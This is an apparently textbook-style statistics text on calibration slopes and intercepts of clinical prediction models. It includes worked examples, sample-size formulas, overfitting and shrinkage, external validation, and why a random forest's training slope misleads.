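The R function val.prob.ci.2 computes all of these results. Its help page, CalibrationCurves' *Calibration performance*, describes it as an adaptation of a function in Harrell's rms package. For the CRAN guide's synthetic example with 500 test cases, it gives a slope of 0.82, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.98, and an intercept of 0.22, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.44.

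### An example with 300 cases

Suppose a model gives 100 cases a probability of 0.1, another 100 a probability of 0.5, and a third 100 a probability of 0.9.

| Predicted probability | Cases | Events | Predicted log-odds | Observed log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 | −2.197 | −1.386 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 80 | 2.197 | 1.386 |

The observed log-odds lie exactly on a straight line through zero, so the slope is 1.386 / 2.197 = 0.63, which means the model is over-confident. The predictions add up to 10 + 50 + 90 = 150 events, and 150 occurred, so the calibration intercept is 0 and the predictions are right on average.

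The standard error of the slope depends on how much information each case carries. A case with fitted probability q contributes q(1 − q), which is 0.16 in the two outer groups and 0.25 in the middle one. Because this example is symmetric around a log-odds of zero, the formula for the standard error is short:

SE(b) = 1 / √(Σ L² · q(1 − q))

The middle group adds nothing to the sum because its log-odds are zero. The sum is 200 × 2.197² × 0.16 ≈ 154.5, so the standard error is 0.080 and the 95% interval runs from 0.47 to 0.79. The interval excludes 1, so the model is almost certainly over-confident, but the degree of over-confidence is less clear. A predicted 90% corresponds to an event rate of 74% at a slope of 0.47 and 85% at a slope of 0.79.

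The standard error of the calibration intercept is 1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)) = 1 / √43 = 0.15, which gives an interval from −0.30 to 0.30. An error of 0.30 would mean the predicted odds are off by a factor of 1.35. This formula assumes a slope of 1, which is wrong in this example. A robust ("sandwich") standard error doesn't make that assumption and is slightly larger, at 0.18.

With a tenth of the data, each group has 10 cases, and the groups have 2, 5 and 8 events. The slope is still 0.63 and the intercept still 0, but both standard errors grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The interval for the slope now runs from 0.13 to 1.13, so these 30 cases are compatible with a model whose predictions are nearly worthless and with one that is slightly under-confident. The symmetric interval is only rough in samples this small. A profile-likelihood interval, which contains every slope that a likelihood-ratio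 test doesn't reject, runs from 0.17 to 1.20.

All these intervals assume that the model is fixed and the cases are independent. But patients in the same hospital tend to resemble each other, and the CRAN guide stresses that the analysis has to account for such clusters. When predictions are pooled across cross-validation folds, the simple interval also omits the variation between the fitted models.

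### How many cases a validation needs

Researchers long chose the sample size for validation studies by a rule of thumb based on the number of events. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes drawn from a large data set. They recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

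The number of events doesn't determine the precision of the slope, though. In the 300-case example, the 50 events in the middle group contributed nothing to it. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell and colleagues therefore proposed using simulation to choose the sample size. The method is to generate many data sets of a given size under assumed conditions, measure how precise the estimates are, and increase the size until they are precise enough.

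Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, replaced most of that work with a formula. It requires three averages over the population in which the model will be tested, where q is again the fitted probability:

A = average of q(1 − q)

B = average of L · q(1 − q)

C = average of L² · q(1 − q)

The number of cases needed for a chosen standard error of the slope is then

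N = A / (SE² · (A · C − B²))

The researcher first assumes a true slope and intercept, normally 1 and 0, and a distribution for the predicted log-odds L, often taken from the study that developed the model. The researcher then simulates a million values of L from that distribution and averages the three quantities over them.

Riley and colleagues apply the formula to a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg. Its predicted log-odds roughly followed a normal distribution with a mean of −1.75 and a standard deviation of 1.47, which gives A = 0.1289, B = −0.1237 and C = 0.2784. They wanted a 95% interval with a width of 0.2, such as 0.9 to 1.1, which requires a standard error of 0.051. The formula gives 2,407 patients, about 529 of them with a clot, far more than either rule of thumb gives.

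The bracket A · C − B² is small when the predictions are close together, so estimating the slope precisely then takes more cases. The number needed also depends on the assumed slope. In the three-group design, an interval 0.2 wide would take about 750 cases if the true slope were 0.63 and about 1,330 if it were 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are over-confident and the true risks are closer to 50%, where each outcome gives more information about the slope. Assuming a slope of 1 is therefore usually the cautious choice.

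In a less technical guide, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, the same group (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) works through a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, as 43% do. Estimating the slope with an interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients. For the precision they chose, estimating the ratio of observed to expected events takes 423 patients and the AUC 347. They also simulated 100 validation studies of a perfectly calibrated model at each sample size and drew the calibration curves to see how far they would stray by chance.

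| Patients | Events | Width of the slope's 95% interval | Typical spread of the simulated curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 0.61 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 466 | 200 | 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| 949 | 408 | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 2,137 | 918 | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.10 |

The widths in the first two rows follow from the third, because width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients. With 100 events, a perfectly calibrated model could easily have an estimated slope of 0.75 or 1.25. Riley and colleagues consider 949 patients a sensible target, because more than doubling the sample narrows the curves only slightly. With 949 patients, an estimated slope of 1 is compatible with true slopes from 0.85 to 1.15, and a predicted 90% could correspond to an event rate from 87% to 93%. That is probably precise enough for most decisions, but a researcher who cares about a narrow band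 of risks should simulate the curves and check their spread in that band.

The hardest input to supply is the distribution of the predicted log-odds. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) derives simpler formulas by assuming that this distribution is normal. Riley and colleagues warn against assuming this by default, because real distributions can be skewed or have two peaks, and they suggest a pilot study when nothing is known about the distribution. If the validation data already exist, the researcher can put the actual predictions into the formula and calculate the expected precision before looking at any outcomes.

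### Predictions of exactly 0 or 1

A random forest whose trees vote predicts a probability of 0 when no tree votes for the event. A nearest-neighbour model does the same when none of the neighbours it uses had the event. The log-odds of 0 is minus infinity, so a regression can't use these predictions.

The usual remedy is to clip the predictions. The analyst picks a small number ε, raises every prediction below ε to ε, and lowers every prediction above 1 − ε to 1 − ε. The choice of ε can determine the result. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for 100 cases, 50 of which have the event, and 0 for another 100 cases, one of which has it. The observed log-odds are 0 in the first group and ln(1/99) = −4.60 in the second.

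| Zeros clipped to | Their log-odds | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | −13.82 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The slope ranges from a value that indicates severe over-confidence to a perfect score, even though every row uses the same model and data. The intercept barely changes because it depends on the total number of predicted events, and clipping adds at most one event to that total. The slope also depends heavily on the single event in the second group. Without that event, the slope would be infinite for any ε, because no finite slope fits an event rate of zero.

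Some functions handle this problem by stopping with an error, others by deleting the cases and printing a warning, and others by clipping the probabilities. For example, a recalibration function in an R package documented on R-universe limits them to a range from "eps" to 1 − eps before fitting. Deletion is the worst of these options because it removes every prediction of exactly 0 or 1, and a wrong prediction of that kind is the most serious error a model can make. In the example, deletion would leave only predictions of 0.5, which are not enough to estimate a slope.

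A defensible ε reflects how finely the model can distinguish probabilities. A forest of 500 voting trees can't output a probability between 0 and 1/500, so half that step, 0.001, is a reasonable value. The same reasoning gives 0.05 for a model that uses ten nearest neighbours. A paper should report ε, the number of clipped cases, and the slope for at least one other value of ε. If the slope changes much, it reflects the clipping rule more than the model.

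Some predicted probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are rounding errors. A neural network usually computes log-odds and then converts them to a probability, and in single-precision arithmetic log-odds above about 17 become a probability of exactly 1. Taking the log-odds directly from the network avoids the problem. Predictions saved to two decimal places need to be replaced with the unrounded values.

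### A line on the probability scale gives a different slope

The calibration slope and intercept can differ from the gradient and intercept of a straight line drawn through a calibration plot, which shows observed event rates against predicted probabilities. In the three-group example, the observed rate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 as the prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The line through these points has a gradient of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 and crosses the vertical axis at 0.125, but the calibration slope is 0.63 and the calibration intercept is 0.

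The two slopes can also lead to different diagnoses. Suppose a model predicts 5% for some patients and 20% for others, and its only fault is that it doubles everyone's odds. The true risks are then 2.6% and 11.1%. The calibration slope is exactly 1 and the intercept is −0.69, which correctly describe predicted odds that are too high by a constant factor. On the probability scale, the gradient is (11.1 − 2.6) / (20 − 5) = 0.57. Anyone who read that as a calibration slope would wrongly conclude that the model was badly over-confident.

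If the line is fitted through deciles, the averages of ten equal-sized groups of cases, the result again depends on how the cases are grouped, which Harrell and Lee disliked. An unweighted fit also gives every group equal weight, even though an event rate near 0% or 100% varies less by chance than one near 50%.

*Machine learning-based clinical prediction modeling* (Kernbach and Staartjes, 2020), a guide for clinicians, could lead readers into this mistake. It explains how to plot five or ten groups, then describes the slope as the increase of true risk compared to predicted risk, without mentioning log-odds. Readers who find a published slope with no stated method should check which scale the researchers used.

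### The sign of the intercept

A positive intercept means that the predictions are too low. Kernbach and Staartjes also reverse the meaning of the intercept, writing that a model with an intercept well above 0 generally produces probabilities that are too high, and that a negative intercept means the model underestimates risk.

Their example is a model developed in a country where 10% of patients have the outcome and then applied in a country where 20% have it. They rightly say that the model will underestimate risk, but add that its intercept will be negative. If the model predicts 10% for everyone, the intercept is ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.10/0.90) = +0.81. An analyst who expected a negative number and changed the sign would lower the predictions from 10% to 4.7%, even though the true rate is 20%.

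Checking the sign of a prevents this error, because a must have the same sign as the observed number of events minus the predicted number. A mismatch indicates a mistake in the code, such as an offset with the wrong sign or an outcome coded backwards.

### Testing both values at once

The confidence intervals for a and b each cover one parameter. A joint test checks whether the data are compatible with a = 0 and b = 1 together. The test statistic is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the regression from step 3, which estimates both intercept and slope, and that of the original predictions. If the predictions need no correction, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The p-value for a statistic of x is then e^(−x/2), so the 5% threshold is 5.99.

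In the 300-case example, the log-likelihood of each outer group is 20 · ln(0.1) + 80 · ln(0.9) = −54.48 under the original predictions and 20 · ln(0.2) + 80 · ln(0.8) = −50.04 under the fitted ones. The middle group's log-likelihood is the same under both. The statistic is therefore 2 × 2 × 4.44 = 17.8, with a p-value of 0.0001. With a tenth of the data, the statistic is 1.78 and the p-value is 0.41. For the synthetic data in the CRAN guide, the software prints a statistic of 8.43, labeled "U:Chi-sq", and a p-value of 0.015.

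The statistic splits into an intercept part and a slope part, each with 1 degree of freedom, as Harrell and Lee split unreliability. In the 300-case example, the intercept part is 0 and the slope part is 17.8, so the whole discrepancy comes from the slope.

The p-value is a poor measure of how well calibrated a model is, because it depends heavily on the sample size. With 30 cases, the test failed to detect a slope of 0.63. With 300,000 cases in the same three-group design, it would detect a slope of 0.98 with a p-value below one in ten million, although at that slope a predicted 90% corresponds to an event rate of 89.6%. The estimated slope and intercept, with their intervals, are more useful because they show the direction and size of the error. The test is also meaningless on the training data of a maximum-likelihood logistic regression, where the statistic is always 0.

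### Outcomes with more than two classes

A model that predicts which of k classes a case belongs to, such as a benign, borderline, invasive or metastatic tumour, has k − 1 sets of log-odds, each comparing one class with a reference class. A multinomial logistic regression on these log-odds gives a slope and an intercept for each comparison. In *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models*, Gehringer, Martin and colleagues (2023) use a model that predicts three outcomes of methotrexate treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. For low disease activity compared with the reference outcome, continued higher activity, the slope was 1.01 after optimism correction. On external data, the slope was 0.78 (0.64 to 0.93) and the intercept was 0.53. The slopes depend somewhat on the choice of reference class. A simpler approximation avoids this by treating each class in turn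 as the event and all the others as the non-event. Gehringer and colleagues found no sample-size criteria designed for validating multinomial models, so they applied the binary formulas to each comparison and used the larger result.

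## Tracing a slope or intercept to its cause

A calibration slope of 0.8 on unseen data means that a model's predictions are too extreme, which can have several causes. If the slope comes from cross-validation or a bootstrap, the usual cause is overfitting. In data from another hospital or another decade, weaker predictors or cruder measurements can also produce a slope of 0.8. These causes can affect any prediction model, but the formulas for overfitting below apply to regression. In a random forest, averaging many trees also makes the predictions less extreme, so a slope near 1 doesn't rule out overfitting.

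### How overfitting widens the predictions

Maximum likelihood gets every coefficient slightly wrong, because it fits chance patterns along with real ones. In a new case, these errors add up to some amount of noise in the predicted log-odds. Write L for the predicted log-odds, T for the true log-odds and e for the noise, so that L = T + e. If the noise has no relation to T, the two variances add up, and the calibration slope on new cases is roughly

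b ≈ var(T) / (var(T) + var(e))

Any noise makes this ratio less than 1. If the true log-odds have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.25, the slope is 0.80. A case with an unusually high prediction probably has noise pushing it upwards, so its true risk tends to be lower than predicted. The reverse is true for unusually low predictions. The intercept stays near 0.

The formula doesn't apply to the training data, where the noise is related to the outcomes.

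### Estimating the slope from the model's chi-square

In 1990 the statisticians Hans van Houwelingen and Saskia le Cessie proposed a shortcut that needs only the training data:

shrinkage factor = (χ² − df) / χ²

Here χ² is the model's likelihood-ratio statistic, twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model with no predictors, and df is the number of parameters apart from the intercept. χ² roughly measures the spread of the predicted log-odds relative to sampling error. A useless predictor raises χ² by about 1 on average, so df estimates the contribution of noise and χ² − df estimates the contribution of real effects. The formula therefore estimates var(T) / (var(T) + var(e)).

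A model with χ² = 60 and 12 parameters has a shrinkage factor of (60 − 12)/60 = 0.80. With a calibration slope of 0.80 and a joint intercept of 0, a predicted probability of 90% corresponds to an event rate of about 85%.

Riley, Snell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model* that the count has to include every candidate parameter. If the analyst had picked those 12 parameters from 30 candidates, the factor would be 1 − 30/60 = 0.50. When df exceeds χ², the factor is negative, and the documentation of the R function *shrink.heur* recommends building the model differently.

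The formula is more accurate on average than for any one model. In the gene-variant example, the true risk of illness is 60% for carriers and 40% for non-carriers, and a study has ten patients in each group. The table shows the results for three possible samples.

| Carriers and non-carriers who fall ill | χ² | Shrinkage factor | Actual slope on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 0.81 | −0.24 | 1.00 |
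| 7 and 3 | 3.29 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 8 and 2 | 7.71 | 0.87 | 0.29 |

The shrinkage factor rises as the actual slope falls. When chance exaggerates the difference between the groups, χ² increases and the model looks more trustworthy, although its predictions have become more extreme. The effect is severe here because there are only twenty patients, but it also occurs in milder form in larger samples. Riley and colleagues quote van Houwelingen's own warning that shrinkage "works on the average but may fail in the particular unique problem".

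Van Houwelingen and le Cessie also suggested estimating the shrinkage factor from a calibration regression on cross-validated predictions, and Vach (2001), in *Cross Validation Calibration Based Shrinkage*, examined why that factor tends to be below 1. Bootstrapping can also be used to estimate the factor. Riley and colleagues describe a model of one-year mortality in patients with diabetes starting dialysis, developed from 394 patients and 84 deaths, for which the bootstrap gave a factor of 0.903.

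### Planning a study for a slope of 0.9

The formula suits planning because only the average matters before a study starts. Riley and colleagues recommend collecting enough data for an expected shrinkage factor of at least 0.9, which requires a χ² of at least ten times the number of parameters.

How much each patient adds to χ² depends on how well the predictors work. Riley and colleagues measure this with the Cox–Snell R², a relative of the share of variance explained, defined as 1 − e^(−χ²/n). For a target factor S and an R² expected on new patients, the required number of patients is

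n = df / ((S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S))

Dividing R² by S gives the higher R² that the training data will show. With 20 parameters, an R² of 0.1 and a target S of 0.9, the training R² is 0.111 and each patient adds about 0.118 to χ², so reaching a χ² of 200 takes 1,698 patients. Riley and colleagues also require that a second version of R² drop by no more than 0.05 after correction for optimism, and that the study estimate the overall risk precisely. According to *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026), the shrinkage condition typically requires the most patients.

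The older rule of thumb was ten events per predictor. In the 1,698-patient example, an event rate of 10% gives 8.5 events per parameter and a rate of 30% gives 25.5, but the expected slope is the same. When events are rarer, the highest possible R² is lower, so an R² of 0.1 reflects a stronger model, which overfits less. In Riley and colleagues' two medical examples, the minimum was 4.8 events per parameter for diagnosing Chagas disease and 23 for predicting recurrent blood clots.

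Even when a study is large enough for an expected slope of 0.9, the slope of an individual model can differ from 0.9 by chance. Martin, Bladon and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations*, simulated studies with ten predictors and an event rate of 20%, for which the sample size formula gave a minimum of 897 patients. They fitted models to 100 data sets per scenario and tested each model on a population of 500,000. With complete data, the median slope was close to 0.9, as intended, but only 53% of the models had a slope between 0.9 and 1.1, as expected when the median is near the bottom of that range. When 40% to 60% of patients had missing predictor values, the share fell below 40%. A LASSO penalty raised the median above 0.9, but about as many models as before had slopes outside the range.

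Shamsutdinova and colleagues therefore distinguish a "mean" criterion, under which the average model reaches the target, from an "assurance" criterion, under which a chosen share of models, such as 80%, reaches it. The difference in cost is large. Olaniran, Shamsutdinova and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation*, calculated both for a target slope of 0.90, with ten predictors and an achievable AUC of 0.80:

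| Event rate | Patients for an average slope of 0.90 | Patients for 80% of models to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 590 | 1,311 |
| 5% | 1,566 | 3,515 |

At an event rate of 20%, these numbers correspond to about 12 and 26 events per predictor. A researcher normally develops only one model, so the assurance criterion seems the more sensible choice when the researcher can get enough data.

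Olaniran and colleagues also found that models developed with the closed-form sample size missed their performance target by up to 9.84% when discrimination was high. For a target slope of 0.90, that shortfall would mean a slope of about 0.81. This probably happens because maximum likelihood systematically exaggerates the coefficients when predictors are strong, an effect the simple noise argument leaves out.

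### Many predictors inflate the coefficients

Classical theory keeps the number of predictors fixed as the number of cases grows, and the maximum-likelihood coefficients then centre on their true values. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, instead let both numbers grow in a fixed ratio. They assume that the logistic model is correct, the predictors are independent and normally distributed, and the variance of the true log-odds stays constant. They also assume that no combination of predictors perfectly separates events from non-events, because perfect separation would make the estimated coefficients infinite.

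Under these assumptions, the estimated coefficients centre on the true coefficients multiplied by a factor greater than 1. This factor rises with the number of predictors per case and with the strength of the predictors. It is 1.499 in the main example, which has 4,000 cases, 800 predictors and a true log-odds variance of 5. With ten cases per predictor it is 1.168, and simulations with 8,000 cases matched that value to three decimal places. Coefficients were inflated by the same factor when predictors took only the values 0, 1 and 2, like genetic variants, as when they were normally distributed.

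The coefficients also vary around their inflated averages, which spreads the predictions out further. Sur and Candès give the size of this variation, and solving the calibration regression with their values gives the slope on new cases.

| Cases per predictor | Inflation of coefficients | Variance of predicted log-odds (true value 5) | Calibration slope on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.168 | 7.9 | 0.65 |
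| 5 | 1.499 | 15.7 | 0.38 |

Inflation alone would give slopes of 0.86 and 0.67, so scatter accounts for much of the reduction in slope. At a slope of 0.38, a predicted probability of 90% corresponds to an event rate of about 70%. Sur and Candès note that students often hear that five or ten cases per predictor is reasonably safe.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is over-confident even when cases greatly outnumber predictors. Having more parameters than training cases, which machine-learning researchers often blame for over-confidence, is therefore not the only cause. The proof assumes a correct logistic model, independent normal predictors and no penalty, and it lets the numbers of cases n and predictors d grow together with d/n small. For every prediction above 50%, the actual event rate is then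 lower than predicted by about C · d/n, where C depends on the prediction. Predictions below 50% are too low by the same amount.

The shrinkage formula behaves in the same way. For a given R², χ² grows in proportion to n, so the shortfall from 1, df/χ², is proportional to the number of predictors per case. If d is fixed and only n grows, classical theory predicts errors in either direction about equally often.

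The result depends on the logistic curve as well as on the number of predictors. Bai and colleagues constructed a different S-shaped curve for turning a weighted sum of predictors into a probability. A correctly specified model using that curve was under-confident over part of its range. Their proof does not cover penalised models, and they expect a ridge penalty to reduce the error in general. The assumption of independent normal predictors seems less important, since logistic regression was also over-confident in their experiments on real data.

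### What changes only in external data

A new population can differ from the training population in its event rate, the effects of the predictors, how staff measure those predictors, and the range of patients.

Suppose a disease rises from 5% to 10% of patients, while the predictors keep the same distribution among ill patients and among healthy ones. By Bayes' theorem, every patient's odds of disease rise by the same factor, (0.10/0.90) / (0.05/0.95) = 2.11. Every log-odds therefore rises by ln(2.11), or about 0.75, so the calibration intercept is about 0.75 and the slope is still 1.

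The intercept reflects only the part of a difference in event rate that the predictors don't explain. If a disease is more common only because the patients are older, and the model handles age correctly, the predictions rise along with the event rate and the intercept stays at 0. Van Calster and colleagues note that university hospitals may treat more patients with the event than regional hospitals, and warn that the predictors often explain only some of such differences. They also mention changes over time, such as the growing use of frozen embryos in fertility treatment, which can worsen the calibration of a model that predicts the treatment's success.

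Weaker predictor effects lower the slope. If every coefficient in the new population is 70% of its old value, the true log-odds vary 70% as much as the predicted ones, and the slope is 0.7. Effects could weaken this way if hospitals start giving an effective treatment mainly to high-risk patients. Usually some effects weaken and others don't, so the slope is a kind of average over the predictors.

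Noisier measurements have a similar effect. Suppose a model has one predictor. The development hospital measured it almost perfectly, but the new hospital's measurement errors have a quarter of the predictor's variance. The formula for noise in the log-odds then gives a slope of about 1 / 1.25 = 0.80. If both hospitals had errors this large, the slope would be 1, because the noise would already have weakened the coefficient during development. If only the development hospital had them, the slope would be about 1.25.

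Measurement errors can also be systematic. If a laboratory's readings are all 2 units too high, and the model's coefficient is 0.3 per unit, every predicted log-odds is 0.6 too high, so the calibration intercept is −0.6 and the slope stays at 1. If the readings are instead 25% too high, the slope is 0.80, and the intercept usually changes too.

A narrower range of patient risk lowers the AUC but leaves a well-calibrated model well calibrated. If four equal groups have predicted risks of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, all correct, the AUC is 0.85. If a hospital sees only the two middle groups, the AUC falls to 0.70, but the predictions are still correct, so the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. The slope becomes harder to estimate, though. With 400 patients in either case, its standard error rises from 0.09 to 0.13.

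An overfitted model's slope falls when a new study includes a narrower range of patients. Suppose the true log-odds have a variance of 4 and the noise in the model's predictions has a variance of 1, which gives a slope of 0.80. If the new study restricts the range of the strongest predictor, such as age, the true variance might fall to 1 while the noise from the other coefficients stays about the same. The slope would then be 0.50. Selecting patients on information outside the model can also disturb the calibration. For example, if doctors refer patients with low predicted risks only when something else worries them, the low predictions will be too low.

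The coronary artery disease model that Van Calster and colleagues describe shows why raw event rates are a poor guide to the intercept. In the development data, 31% of the 5,677 patients had the disease, compared with 44% in Innsbruck. Based on these rates alone, the predictions should have been too low in Innsbruck, with an intercept of about +0.56. The actual intercept was −1.04, so the average prediction there must have been well above 44%. Evidently, the Innsbruck patients' predictor values led the model to predict much more disease than they had.

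Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation for that model's slope of 0.63. Even with a Cox–Snell R² of 0.05, 5,677 patients would give a χ² of about 291, and it would take more than 100 candidate parameters to lower the shrinkage factor to 0.63. Weaker effects or different measurements in Innsbruck are more plausible explanations. Refitting the coefficients on the Innsbruck data improved the calibration, as expected under either one.

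### Does the slope measure discrimination?

Weaker predictor effects lower both the slope and the AUC, so the two often move together. Stevens and Poppe found an example in data from 12 studies of deep vein thrombosis. Snell and colleagues had developed a model on 11 of the studies, tested it on the twelfth, and repeated this until each study had been the test set once. Across the 12 tests, the slope had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUC, but only 0.016 with the ratio of expected to observed events and −0.059 with the intercept.

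Stevens and Poppe concluded that the slope alone doesn't measure calibration. They took an equation that predicts the difference between blood pressure at the clinic and at home, and added 30 mm Hg to every prediction. The new equation overestimated the difference in every patient, by between 4 and 60 mm Hg, but its slope was still 1.015. This matters in practice because 17 of 33 validation papers from 2016 and 2017 used the slope as their only measure of calibration.

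The correlation of 0.95 doesn't make the slope a measure of discrimination. Any two of the 12 models shared ten of their 11 development studies, so the models were probably very similar, and most of the variation came from the test data. Where the predictors worked less well, the slope and the AUC both fell. But either can change without the other. Doubling every predicted log-odds halves the slope but leaves the AUC unchanged, and the hospital that saw only the two middle groups had a much lower AUC with the same slope.

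The near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Even if the 12 tests were independent, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.016 would run from about −0.56 to 0.58. The better argument that the slope misses the average error is that adding a constant to every predicted log-odds changes the intercept but can't change the slope.

The article drew a letter titled "Calibration slope versus discrimination slope: shoes on the wrong feet". The discrimination slope is a separate statistic, the average prediction among events minus the average among non-events. *Reply to "Calibration slope versus discrimination slope"* (2020) has the subtitle "validation stands on three feet, not two". In a conference abstract, *Use and misuse of the calibration slope*, Stevens and Poppe (2020) noted that some papers treat spread as part of calibration and others as part of discrimination, and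 that papers with the same authors sometimes differ on this. They proposed that calibration and discrimination are not a dichotomy.

The advice never to report the slope alone is sound. But the slope is better classed as a measure of calibration, because an analyst can correct it by rescaling the log-odds, which changes the probabilities but not the ranking of the patients.

### From the pattern to the cause

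The most useful comparison is between the internal and external slopes. If a model has a slope of 0.90 in internal validation and 0.60 in a new hospital, overfitting accounts for only a small part of the drop below the ideal of 1. The confidence intervals also matter, because a small validation study can produce any of these patterns by chance.

| Pattern on unseen data | Candidate causes | Check that separates them |
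|---|---|---|
| Slope below 1, intercept near 0 | Overfitting; weaker predictor effects; noisier measurements | A low internal slope points to overfitting. If the internal slope is near 1, refit the coefficients on the new data to find weaker effects, and repeat measurements on some patients to estimate the noise. |
| Slope near 1, intercept off | Different baseline risk; a constant measurement error; a different definition of the outcome | Compare outcome definitions and follow-up times, then test both sites' instruments on the same samples. If these agree, a different baseline risk is the likely cause. |
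| Slope below 1, intercept off | Overfitting combined with a different baseline risk; changed predictor effects; readings too high by a constant percentage | Check the internal slope and the units of measurement, then refit the coefficients on the new data. |
| Slope above 1, intercept near 0 | Too strong a penalty; stronger predictor effects; cleaner measurements than in development | An internal slope above 1 points to the penalty. Otherwise, compare the measurement methods and refit the coefficients. |
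| Slope above 1, intercept off | Stronger effects or cleaner measurements combined with a different baseline risk; readings too low by a constant percentage | Test the instruments on the same samples, then refit the coefficients and the intercept. |
| Slope near 1, intercept near 0, AUC lower than before | A narrower range of patients | Compare the standard deviation of the predicted log-odds in the old and new data. |

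## Why a random forest's training slope misleads

A random forest usually has a calibration slope well above 1 on its training data, because each training case's own outcome feeds into its prediction. A slope that high would normally mean that the predictions are too close to the average. On new data, the same forest's slope can be above, below or close to 1, and the training slope is almost useless for predicting how the forest will perform on new cases.

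### How a forest produces a probability

A decision tree divides cases into groups with a series of yes/no questions about the predictors, such as whether a patient is over 50. A random forest is a collection of such trees, each grown from slightly different data. Barreñada, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation*, describe how it estimates probabilities:

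1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training cases.
2. Pick a few predictors at random, often the square root of their total number. Split the sample in two with the question about one of them that best separates events from non-events.
3. Split the new groups in the same way, with a fresh random pick of predictors each time, until a further split would leave a group smaller than a chosen minimum node size. The final groups are the tree's leaves.
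4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for every tree, typically 500 times.
5. For a new case, find its leaf in each tree, take the proportion of events in that leaf, and average the proportions over all trees.

Some programs replace step 5 with a vote. Each tree votes for the most common outcome in the leaf, and the forest's probability is the share of votes for the event. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, object that a share of votes need not be related to a probability. In their simulated example, the event has a probability of 30% when one predictor is negative and 70% when it is positive. If every tree split only at that point, the average leaf proportions would be about 30% and 70%. But the trees would all vote the same way on any given case, so the vote shares would be 0% and 100%. The two methods agree when every leaf contains only cases with the same outcome.

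Leaves of that kind are common because many analysts let the trees grow as deep as possible. Barreñada and colleagues quote a well-known textbook, *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, which allows a minimum node size of 1 because "using full-grown trees seldom costs much". That may be true when a forest only has to pick the more likely outcome, but estimating probabilities is harder.

### Each training case helps to predict itself

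A bootstrap sample contains about 63.2% of the training cases, so in a forest of 500 trees, about 316 are trained on any given case and 184 are not. A fully grown tree trained on the case predicts 1 if it is an event and 0 if it is a non-event, because the case's leaf holds only cases with that outcome. For the other trees, the prediction is made as it would be for a new case.

Write r for the average prediction from the trees that did not include the case. The forest's prediction is then

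for an event: 0.632 · 1 + 0.368 · r

for a non-event: 0.632 · 0 + 0.368 · r

If r is 0.3, a training patient with the event gets a prediction of about 0.74, and one without it gets about 0.11. No tree contains a new patient's outcome, so a new patient with the same predictor values would get about 0.3, a value that doesn't appear among the training predictions.

Because r lies between 0 and 1, an event's prediction can't fall much below 0.63, and a non-event's can't rise much above 0.37. The share of trees that include a case varies, but with 500 trees it rarely falls outside the range from 57% to 70%. Every event therefore ranks above every non-event, and the training AUC would be 1 even if the outcomes were assigned at random.

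In *Why do Random Forests Work?*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024) examine the same asymmetry by writing each prediction as a weighted average of the training outcomes. They consider fully grown trees without bootstrap sampling, so each tree's prediction is the outcome of a single training case. For a training case, every tree returns that case's own outcome, so averaging more trees changes nothing. For a new case, different trees can return the outcomes of different training cases. If a forest has two trees and they use different training cases, each outcome has a weight of one half. The forest therefore smooths its predictions for new cases but not for training cases.

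In their simulations, which had 500 training cases and a continuous outcome, this difference shrank rapidly as the trees became shallower, but it also occurred in forests that did not fit the training data perfectly. Forests with 100, 200 and 500 leaves per tree had very different errors on the training data and almost the same error on new cases.

Larger leaves reduce a training case's influence on its own prediction. Suppose a case makes up a share w of its leaf, and the event rate in the rest of the leaf is r. The forest then predicts r + 0.632w(1 − r) if the case is an event and r − 0.632wr if it is not. These predictions differ by 0.632w, which is 0.63 for a leaf with one case and 0.03 for a leaf with 20. The difference is larger in real forests because the algorithm chooses splits that group cases with the same outcome into the same leaf.

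### Separation and infinite slopes

The log-odds of 0.74 and 0.11 are about 1.06 and −2.09. Suppose all events in the training data have the higher prediction and all non-events the lower one. With a joint intercept of 0, the calibration regression gives these fitted probabilities:

| Slope b | Fitted probability for events | Fitted probability for non-events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 11% |
| 3 | 96% | 0.2% |
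| 10 | 99.997% | less than 1 in a billion |

As with the nearest-neighbour rule that memorised its training cases, the fit improves with every increase in b, so no finite slope is best. Statisticians call this separation. Software usually still prints a finite slope, because it stops after a set number of steps or when further improvement becomes tiny. The printed value depends on the stopping rule as well as the forest.

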